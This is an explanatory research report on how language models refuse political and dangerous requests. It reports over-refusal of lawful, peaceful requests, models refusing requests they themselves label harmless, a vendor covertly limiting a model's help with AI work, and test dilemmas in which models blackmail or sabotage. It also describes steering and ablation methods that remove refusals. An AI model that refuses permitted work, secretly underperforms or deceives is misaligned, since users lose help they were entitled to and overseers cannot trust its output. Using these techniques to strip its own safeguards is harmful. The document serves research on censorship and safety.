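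According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, a company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer for the tests. When testers sample 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. If this is right, the standard limits over-refusal as well as requiring refusal.

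The same list, labels and tests cover political and non-political risks, so the method doesn't depend on the subject. Officials would only have to add a new subject to the list to make models refuse it. It is less clear how strictly they enforce the standard, and CSET doubts that they can enforce its more demanding parts because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### The same request in three settings

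To study political refusals, Liu and colleagues gave ten models 216 political requests about 18 policies, including a pension reform and new voter ID rules. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed.

Half the requests were for help organising other people, for example in a petition, a boycott or a strike. The other half were for help with a task the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. In each half, equal numbers of users supported and opposed the government's policy. All the activities described were lawful and peaceful.

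The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The small open models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Models | Set in China (%) | Set abroad (%) | Set in a fictional place (%) | Organising others (%) | Acting alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
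| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request when it was set in China than abroad. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The models treated foreign and fictional places almost alike, so the mention of a place did not cause the difference.

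The activity is the same in each version, but the danger to the user may differ. Organising a strike could be much riskier in Guangzhou than in Lyon, and a cautious model might decline for that reason. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the American models' results fairly well. Those models refused almost no requests from people acting alone. Asking for help organising others raised their refusal rate by 22 percentage points when the user opposed the government, but by only seven when the user supported it. Since nearly all these refusals concerned China, they must have refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition to a Chinese policy.

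Concern for the user explains the Chinese models' refusals less well, because the models often refused to help people who supported the government, who would presumably face less risk.

### Organising and criticism

Liu and colleagues start from earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate harsh criticism of the government but remove posts that could lead to collective action. On this view, censors care more about whether a post might lead people to organise than about whether it supports the government. A model that followed the same logic would refuse to help organise even a pro-government rally.

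The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for a government policy, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support alone. When the request opposed a policy, they refused 65.7% of requests to organise and 41.7% of requests to express opposition alone. On average, organising raised refusals by 27.1 percentage points and opposing the government raised them by 15.0.

To test whether these models are more likely to refuse requests about organising of any kind, Liu and colleagues added 12 requests about community activities such as a charity book drive. For those, organising raised refusals by only eight points. The difference between political and community organising is uncertain, though, because an analysis that accounted for having only four Chinese models found that chance alone could produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time.

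Results also varied widely between companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen and 19 in Kimi, but lowered them by 2 in DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the largest gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad, at 79 points. So the models don't all follow one rule against collective action, and DeepSeek seems to respond mainly to whether a request is about China.

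The Chinese models also refused far more criticism than the theory predicts. They refused 41.7% of requests from people who wanted to criticise a policy on their own, averaged over all three settings. Even if they had refused every such request set in China, they would have had to refuse about one in eight of the others to reach that average. They must therefore have refused some criticism of foreign or fictional governments too.

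This happened even though the models could tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues gave them the same requests in Chinese and asked them to classify each one instead of helping with it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo requests as not mobilising anyone. Yet a provisional comparison with the English results suggests that they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way. Doubao often declined even to classify. It refused to label requests to organise people in China in 61 of 72 attempts, but refused to label only one other political request. Zhao and colleagues similarly found models representing a request as harmless and still refusing it.

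Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse broadly because answering a forbidden question would be worse for them than declining a permitted one. Ordinary safety training could also cause the excess refusals, by spreading to subjects that sound sensitive, as it did in the experiments that trained models on a single subject.

### Deflecting in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had about the same effect, raising the Chinese models' refusals by 29 points. But the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18.

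Some of this change came from the models deflecting requests instead of refusing them outright. A deflection gives only part of the help, while hedging heavily or steering the user towards official channels. The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap in Chinese between requests about China and those about other countries to 32 points, which is still about half the gap in English. A tester who counted only outright refusals would therefore overestimate how much help these models give in Chinese, especially with requests about China.

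### What might have caused these refusals

The experiment shows that the country named in a request changes a model's behaviour, but not that Chinese law caused this. Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, design and company policies. Liu and colleagues also cannot tell whether the refusals come from pretraining, refusal training or a separate filter. They counted a request as refused even when a company's filter blocked it before the model could reply.

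Another of their comparisons shows that we can learn little from each country's average. They tested the models on 58 requests for help with political repression, such as rigging an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others, while the American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others. The gap between the two groups was therefore 24.1 percentage points for political requests and 5.7 for the others, a difference of 18.4 points.

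Sorting the eight models into two groups at random would produce a difference at least this large 24% of the time. The difference disappears if GPT-4o and Gemini, the two American models that refused least, are excluded. The requests were also for help with repression, so a high refusal rate is hardly evidence of censorship.

### Politicians at home and abroad

Noels and colleagues looked for refusals in a simpler task. They asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia for information about 2,371 political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations, though some models didn't support all of them. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 replies were refusals, but several models refused more often about figures from their developer's own country.

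The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT most often refused questions about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and DeepSeek declined to discuss the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. Its overall refusal rate was much lower with the optional filters off. France's Mistral refused more often than most Western models, particularly when asked in Arabic.

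Some of these refusals were probably not censorship. Mistral sometimes replied that it had no information about a person, which may have been true. The model that graded the replies also made mistakes. When Gemini replied that two famous people were called Michael Collins, the grader marked this as a refusal.

The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. Gemini and DeepSeek sometimes returned an error instead of a reply, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often used identical wording for very different people. Noels and colleagues take both as signs of a separate filter. They assume that refusals with more varied wording come from the model's own training. These were most common in YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral. YandexGPT gave both identical and varied refusals, so political refusals within one company's service may come from more than one source.

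A model can also omit information without refusing. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a reply about a person left out a type of wrongdoing or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but seemed to omit more about them. The evidence is thin, because alleged crimes met the 80% threshold for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures.

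*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) included prompts adapted to six countries and found that seven models were most likely to refuse those about China and Russia and least likely to refuse those about the United States and France. Four of the seven models came from American developers and only two from Chinese companies. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that American models also refuse more when a request concerns China, so political refusals are not limited to the politics of a developer's own country.

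### Refusing without reasoning

To find out whether political and safety refusals share a mechanism, researchers have to look inside models. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) first used refusals of harmful requests to calculate a refusal direction for each of eight open models, giving more weight to requests that the model refused more firmly. Subtracting this direction cut the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B would refuse a harmful request from 0.92 to 0.11, and adding it raised the probability for ordinary instructions from 0.01 to 0.93. They describe the technique as "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship", so a censor could use it as easily as someone trying to avoid censorship. But they tested this direction on harmful and harmless requests, not on a set of political ones.

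Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, showed a different pattern. Such models normally write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer. These three left that space empty for 60% to 75% of political requests that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to, but for no more than about 5% of harmful or harmless requests.

The difference is even clearer among the requests the models refused. The next table shows the share of refusals made without reasoning, calculated from the rates Cyberey and Evans report.

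| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Harmful requests refused (%) | Share of those refusals without reasoning (%) | Political requests refused (%) | Share of those refusals without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.6 | 15 | 25.0 | 99 |
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 19 | 32.4 | 97 |
| 32 billion parameters | 25.7 | 10 | 43.6 | 95 |

These models usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request, sometimes noting that it might break their guidelines, but almost never before refusing a political one. They answered another 33% to 44% of the political requests, also without reasoning, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's position.

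Cyberey and Evans calculated a second direction, based on how likely a model was to skip its reasoning. Subtracting it made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to reason. The model then explained why the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China, so its earlier silence had not been due to a lack of information. Political requests scored highest along this direction, followed by harmful requests and then harmless ones.

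An empty reasoning space doesn't seem to cause many refusals by itself. When Rager and colleagues forced a larger, 70-billion-parameter model from the same family to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. They suspect the empty space is a sign that the model has memorised replies in line with the party's views.

Their results may conflict with those of Cyberey and Evans in one respect. In a sample of replies from the 70-billion-parameter model, 96% of refusals came without reasoning, even though the model refused requests about many kinds of illegal activity as well as political subjects. That sample may have contained mostly political refusals, or the larger model may skip its reasoning for harmful requests too.

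### Removing political refusals but keeping safety refusals

A better test of separate mechanisms is to disable political refusals and see whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried this on three Qwen models in *Refusal Steering*. They compared each model's activations on political requests it refused with those on ordinary requests it answered, then steered the model away from refusal.

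The difference in means between the two groups worked less well than an adjusted version:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference in means, Σ measures how much the answered requests vary in each direction, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which answered requests vary a lot. In the toy example from the start of the report, Δ was (4, 3). Suppose the two coordinates vary independently across the answered requests, with variances of 4 and 1. Dividing each coordinate of Δ by its variance gives (1, 3), which points mostly along the second coordinate. The first coordinate might reflect a topic or writing style that has little to do with refusal.

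García-Ferrero and colleagues measured political refusals with 340 requests about Chinese politics. They measured safety with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests for help with fraud, disinformation and other harms. A language model judged the replies, counting deflections and government-aligned answers as refusals. The table compares their best result with three others.

| Model and direction | Political refusals, before (%) | Political refusals, after (%) | Harmful requests refused, before (%) | Harmful requests refused, after (%) |
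|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B, adjusted direction from varied examples | 92 | 24 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 80B, difference in means from examples about China | 92 | 33 | 99 | 81 |
| Qwen 4B with reasoning, adjusted direction from varied examples | 81 | 35 | 98 | 78 |
| Qwen 4B without reasoning, adjusted direction from varied examples | 89 | 33 | 99 | 55 |

In the 80-billion-parameter model, the best direction removed most political refusals and left refusals of JailbreakBench's harmful requests unchanged. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't try to remove every political refusal, because some of the political requests called for insurrection. In the smaller models, the same method also removed many refusals of harmful requests. The researchers believe that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the smaller ones merge them.

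Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler direction also reduced safety in the large model. The adjustment worked best with the varied examples, which included mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. A developer who looked only at the simpler direction might have concluded that the two kinds of refusal couldn't be separated.

The best result could also be explained by the model's political refusals being weaker than its safety refusals. JailbreakBench contains plainly harmful requests, which the model may refuse so firmly that a small amount of steering makes no difference. Researchers could check this by testing harmful requests that the model only just refuses, or by trying to remove safety refusals while keeping political ones. The steering also reduced the model's accuracy on difficult engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, so its effects were not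 limited to politics.

García-Ferrero and colleagues then reversed the steering to make the same large model refuse political questions from around the world, such as whether Britain's health service was collapsing. Gentle steering raised the refusal rate on these questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general requests, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in over-refusal. When they increased the steering further, towards refusing every political question, the model also refused most general requests.

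When Joad and colleagues steered models strongly along directions for particular kinds of refusal, the models similarly refused almost everything. Both results would make sense if politics and danger had separate triggers that fed into a shared refusal mechanism. Weakening the political trigger would then leave the danger trigger working, but a strong enough push towards refusal would reach the shared mechanism and affect every subject. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest adding a condition, as in the method of Lee and colleagues, so that steering applies only to political requests.

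### Taking the politics out of a request

Yadav and colleagues removed the politics from the request instead of weakening the refusal. They wrote 3,600 political prompts. Half were based on tweets removed under the platform's rules or at a government's request, and half on prompts likely to trigger censorship in Chinese models.

Replacing each prompt with a question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics reduced complete refusals from 37.4% to 7.0% in GPT-4o, from 38.7% to 4.8% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 32.5% to 0.9% in Llama 3.3 70B. Refusals fell less, from 25.8% to 11.8%, in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

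Yadav and colleagues treat the remaining refusals as censorship, since naming a topic is not harmful. By that measure, all seven models censored something, though Llama 3.3 70B did so very rarely. The large drops in refusals suggest that the models were responding mainly to what a prompt said or asked about a topic, not to the topic alone. But a question about whether a model can discuss a subject is much easier to answer than a provocative prompt about it, so this is a weaker test than a boundary pair.

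They also tried to erase politics from the activations of two small models using LEACE, which changes activations so that no linear classifier can tell political prompts from comparison prompts about other taboo subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the original prompts fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21.0% to 9.4%. If these refusals had depended only on danger, erasing politics should have made little difference.

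The erasure may have removed more than political content. When Yadav and colleagues applied it to Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier stopped giving usable answers. A drop in refusals could therefore come from damage to the model as well as from the loss of a political cue. Checking refusals of non-political dangers, as García-Ferrero and colleagues did, would help distinguish these causes. Still, the size of the fall in Llama's refusals suggests that political content can contribute to refusals in a model from an American company, whose developers were not subject to China's rules.

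### Discovering which political subjects a model refuses

All these experiments depend on someone choosing the right questions. Rager and colleagues designed their crawler for testers who don't know what a model has learned to refuse. The crawler starts the model's reply with the opening of a list of forbidden topics, and the model continues the list. The crawler then uses each new topic to start another list. To check a topic, the crawler has the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. It records the topic as refused if the model declines at least half the time.

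On Tulu 3, the crawler found 30 of the 36 topics in the published refusal data. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28, so the crawler added little there.

Across the models that Rager and colleagues examined, refusals of illegal activities were similar, but political refusals differed greatly. In the 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, their method found refusals that direct questions had failed to reveal, about Taiwan, human rights, protests, censorship, COVID-19 and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered requests on these subjects.

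This comparison provides some of the evidence about causes that Liu and colleagues could not provide. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with further training, so the further training evidently introduced its political refusals. It did not remove Llama's refusals of dangerous requests. The crawler can't show whether DeepSeek intended the political refusals, because a model can pick up refusals accidentally from its training text. It also detects only refusals, so it would miss a model that answers every question but leaves out the sensitive parts.

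The American company Perplexity later retrained the same DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship. Rager and colleagues confirmed that the full version of Perplexity's model answered requests on ten groups of political subjects. But a compressed version, which stored the weights less precisely to save computing power, refused requests on all ten. Perplexity had been offering the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem by April 2025. Its retraining had apparently suppressed the political refusals without removing whatever produced them. Refusals of dangerous requests can survive retraining in a similar way, since a handful of examples restored them in models that had lost them.

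## Could a training method work for dangers and fail for other subjects?

Any training method developers use today that works for dangers would probably work for other subjects too. Chinese models' political refusals show that refusal training can suppress subjects that pose no danger, but not that it works as well for them as for dangers. If a method worked enough better for dangers, it could still be specific to hazards.

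### The label argument

The argument against a hazard-specific method has three steps:

1. Training responds only to labels. The developer marks some requests for refusal, or some replies as better, and the training program adjusts the model to match. It does the same calculation whether the marked requests are about nerve agents or pensions.
2. A pretrained model already represents most subjects clearly. It has learned from text about pensions, gardening and medieval battles as well as nerve agents, so training can link refusal to any of them.
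3. Whoever writes the labels therefore chooses what the model suppresses.

Written policies don't avoid the first step, because the developer writes those too.

The second step is less certain, because a model may not represent a fine distinction clearly enough for training to use it. This is more of a problem for someone who wants hazard-specific refusal than for a censor. A model can refuse all of virology just by recognising the subject, but to refuse only the dangerous part, it must also distinguish a question about enhancing a virus from one about designing a vaccine.

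The argument also leaves open how many labeled examples each subject would need. Labels might be able to suppress any subject, but some could need a hundred times as many examples as others.

### The argument applied to censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the argument most fully in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They call alignment methods, which developers use to make models follow human intentions and values, "purpose-agnostic tools". ICML (2026), a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper its award for an outstanding position paper.

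If the same technique can suppress bomb-making instructions and historical facts, misuse has to depend on the purpose or effect. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about some cases, such as where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They consider a use to be misuse under even the strictest definition if it does either of two things:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information.
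- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

This definition would cover refusing to discuss a massacre but not refusing to help enhance a pathogen. A company's policy of refusing all election questions to avoid bad publicity is harder to classify, especially if the company tells its users about the policy.

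Ball and Hackemann focus on governments and the companies that train models. They compare what misusing alignment methods would require at each of three stages.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Training after pretraining | Controls on a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
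| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The controls that are easiest to apply are the shallowest, and they can be imprecise. Elon Musk's company apparently changed the political views of its chatbot, Grok, by editing its standing instructions. According to Ball and Hackemann, some of these changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic replies.

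The paper also cites a 2024 report that China's internet regulator required companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 requests that their models must decline. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A single refusal dataset could therefore cover politics along with other subjects, as the label argument implies. But none of the paper's examples compares how well a method works on dangerous subjects with how well it works on harmless ones.

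Ball and Hackemann do not call for alignment research to stop. They argue that criminals and terrorists could exploit models without safeguards, and that the stakes will rise as AI systems act more independently. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the risk, since governments can ban foreign models and laws in democracies protect users. They reply that legal protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it, and that the US constitution might even protect companies that manipulate their own models. So far, the paper seems to have received only award notices and summaries, with no published reply.

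### Does danger have a head start?

Models may learn danger more easily than other subjects because they already have a harm direction. Earlier results fit this idea. A handful of examples can restore lost refusals of dangerous requests, and the models that Jain and colleagues trained refused unsafe requests more reliably than any other kind of request.

But those models had usually already learned to refuse dangerous requests or seen many examples of them. Their advantage may come from earlier labels rather than from danger itself. That advantage also matters little once a developer has a few hundred examples. Kasliwal and colleagues needed only about 700 examples to make a model refuse almost all mild legal requests.

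A model may not need to know much about a subject to refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They then trained the largest models to refuse common health questions but follow ordinary instructions.

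One model had been trained on text in which a placeholder replaced every medical word or phrase that a classifier detected. It refused new health questions about twice as often as a model trained on the full text, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. If so, a developer could make any subject, dangerous or not, easier to refuse by first removing it from the training data.

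Whether refusals were specific to health questions depended on how researchers removed medical text from the training data. When they removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

### Judging answers by their consequences

Safe-completion training may not transfer as well to an arbitrary subject, because a blanket ban leaves no harmless part of an answer to reward. This is an inference from the method's design, not an experimental result.

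A determined developer could get around this by judging replies by a different consequence. A government could ask whether a reply would make a strike easier to organise, where OpenAI asks whether it would make harmful action easier. The model could then explain the history of strikes but refuse to draft a leaflet or plan a meeting. Most of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested already refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion.

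Judging consequences could therefore prevent a blanket ban on discussing a subject, but it would not protect a peaceful activity that the policy treats as harmful.

### Who can remove knowledge?

Only someone who controls a model's pretraining can filter the data it learns from, but they can use filtering to remove knowledge of harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained on data in which medical words and phrases had been replaced, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

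Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed dangerous and harmless subjects with the same method. They added a small module to each layer of a model for every subject they might want to remove, and directed much of what the model learned about that subject into its modules. The output of a layer is the sum of its active modules:

h = m₁E₁ + m₂E₂ + … + mₙEₙ

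Here E₁ is the output of the main module, which always stays on, and the other terms are the outputs of the subject modules. Each *m* is a switch, set to 1 to keep a subject or 0 to remove it.

One experiment tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The method matched data filtering at both removing and keeping knowledge of them. In an earlier test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues picked four topics alphabetically. When they kept stories about alien encounters, the model predicted them almost as well as an ordinary model. When they removed stories about deadlines, the model predicted those only as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training, compared with 65% for filtering.

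The method could also let more people remove knowledge from a model. After one training run, whoever operates the model can switch subjects off without retraining it, but only subjects that were given modules before training.

Governments that don't train models can also influence pretraining. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, because so much of the text available in it reflects state control.

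### Refusing for a reason

A model that refuses because it understands why an answer is harmful might resist a ban with no good reason. There is evidence that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps training carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It behaved unethically in 22% of tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

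However, the developer supplies the reasons. In Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), *Model Spec Midtraining*, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by affordability. Another copy trained on documents that explained the same preferences by pro-American values. Both copies then learned the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions.

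Neither value is about danger. A censor could write similar documents explaining that criticism of the government threatens social stability, and the model might then refuse kinds of criticism that never appeared in its refusal training.

Explanations may make a model less likely to resist a rule. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. This effect is useful when the rules are good, but a censor would also want it.

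A model can also recognise that a rule is unjust and still enforce it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 language model configurations on invented requests for help evading rules. Most of the rules were unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

The models refused or deflected 75.4% of requests to evade such rules. They still declined 59.6% of the time when an answer needed no independently dangerous knowledge. In 56.5% of the replies that didn't help, the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true figure is probably lower, because the language model that graded the replies found such reasoning more often than human reviewers did.

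Whether a rule was just did make some difference. The models helped with 24.6% of these requests, compared with 4.2% when the rule was just and properly applied. But the rules in this test came from landlords, employers, governments and others, not from the models' developers, so Pattison and colleagues didn't test whether a model would resist its own training.

Even if reasons could make a model resist bad bans, they might also make it resist legitimate instructions. simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that refusals strong enough to withstand every attempt at misuse could embed values that have this effect. The argument is speculative and rests on a single incident. But a developer who wanted a model to reject bad bans would have to trust its judgement about which bans were bad, and a censor could avoid the resistance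 by starting from a pretrained model without those values.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Some researchers would handle the most dangerous abilities separately from general training in good behaviour. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) define capability control as putting limits on what a model can do, which must hold even when someone tries to get around them. They think alignment depends on context, so attackers can disguise a harmful request as an educational one. Under capability control, a model would never give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

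Siddiqui and colleagues propose combining filtered training data, changes to the model and external controls, because each can fail on its own. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model would need separate limits because of these disguised requests. Even if dangerous knowledge is too interconnected to remove, they argue, making it harder to obtain still stops most attackers. They acknowledge that a model could piece together removed knowledge from harmless facts.

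They suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss attributed to alignment, including over-refusal, but they do not test this.

A separate list of forbidden abilities would be easier to inspect than a long policy covering everything from pathogens to song lyrics. But the same methods could enforce any list, and someone still has to decide what goes on it. Fixed limits also don't account for context, which is sometimes the only way to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

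If capability control succeeded, the contents of the list would matter even more. Ball and Hackemann describe a view that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, protect freedom as VPNs do when they let people avoid internet censorship. Capability control aims to make jailbreaks fail, so information about a political subject on the list would be as hard to get as information about a pathogen.

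### The same examples with different labels

The most direct test would change only the labels. Suppose researchers write 400 requests, half about gardening and half about cookery, with half of each group asking for something dangerous, such as how to extract a poison. They then train two copies of the same model on all 400, one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to refuse requests about gardening.

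| Request | Labelled by danger | Labelled by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, about gardening | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, about gardening | Answer | Refuse |
| Dangerous, about cookery | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless, about cookery | Answer | Answer |

Each copy learns to refuse 200 requests and answer 200 others. The dangers would have to be mild or fictional, because one copy learns to answer dangerous questions about cookery. The refusals should also have the same form in both copies, because Kim and Kim showed that the wording of training replies affects what triggers refusal.

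The researchers would then compare three results:

- **Examples needed:** the smallest training set that produces, say, 90% refusal of new requests that the model should refuse and no more than 5% over-refusal.
- **Spread:** how often each copy refuses requests on subjects that were not in its training.
- **Persistence:** how many of its refusals survive further training on ordinary text, or attempts to get around them.

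If a model needed 40 examples to learn to refuse dangerous requests and 400 to learn to refuse gardening requests, the tenfold difference would hardly stop a developer who can generate examples automatically from training the gardening refusals. The method would be hazard-specific only if the copy trained to refuse gardening requests never reached the refusal target, or if its refusals disappeared under conditions where refusals of dangerous requests survived.

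Researchers should run the test on a pretrained model and on one that has already learned to refuse. If the method worked better for dangers than for other subjects only in the second model, the difference would probably come from that model's earlier refusal training. Researchers could also train a third copy with random labels. If it memorised its examples but refused new requests at random, this would confirm that labels work only when they mark something the model can recognise.

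No published study appears to have run this experiment, though several come close. Kasliwal and colleagues trained separate models on crime and on mild legal requests, but nearly all the models refused almost every new request in their own category, so the results can't show which subject needed fewer examples. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't train a model on their religion dataset, so they couldn't compare politics with religion.

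Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. They used a different method for each, and the order of training affected the results. Training on safety first and knowledge second left models with high safety refusal rates but substantially reduced their general ability and factual accuracy. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each set of labels.

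Roland and colleagues come closest to testing this, using a single method for dangerous and harmless subjects, with about 40 million tokens for each. But they removed knowledge instead of teaching refusal, so their results don't show whether refusal training works better for dangerous subjects than for harmless ones.

### Auditing, competing models and disclosure

If the methods can't be limited to dangers, outsiders have to check what developers use them for. Ball and Hackemann want companies to give independent auditors their policies, methods and training data. This doesn't help when a company is beyond the reach of the law, or when the state is the censor, so they also propose standard tests of censorship and political bias, covering many countries, that outsiders can run without a company's help.

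Such tests are hard to design. Rager and colleagues first looked for forbidden topics by asking simple questions such as "What do you think of [topic]?" These questions revealed refusals about fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depended on how a user asked, such as when the user asked for the model's personal preferences. García-Ferrero and colleagues also point out that their steering method can make a model change the subject or leave out information, which a count of refusals would miss.

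Ball and Hackemann's second remedy is to keep many competing models available, because users can't act on what an audit finds if they have no alternative. But companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, since training a separate model for each region costs more. Competition also helps people avoid justified refusals, because users who can switch from a model that won't discuss Tiananmen can also switch from one that won't discuss pathogens.

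They also want users to learn that models can withhold information, and they want researchers to discuss the misuse of their own methods. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), Ball argues that users should be able to understand what a system provides, withholds or refuses to answer.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how much disclosure can achieve. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in the model's system card about requests for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic had limited Fable's effectiveness on work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips, because recent models could speed up their own development. After criticism from open-source advocates and safety researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days (The Next Web, 2026), but it kept them in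 place.
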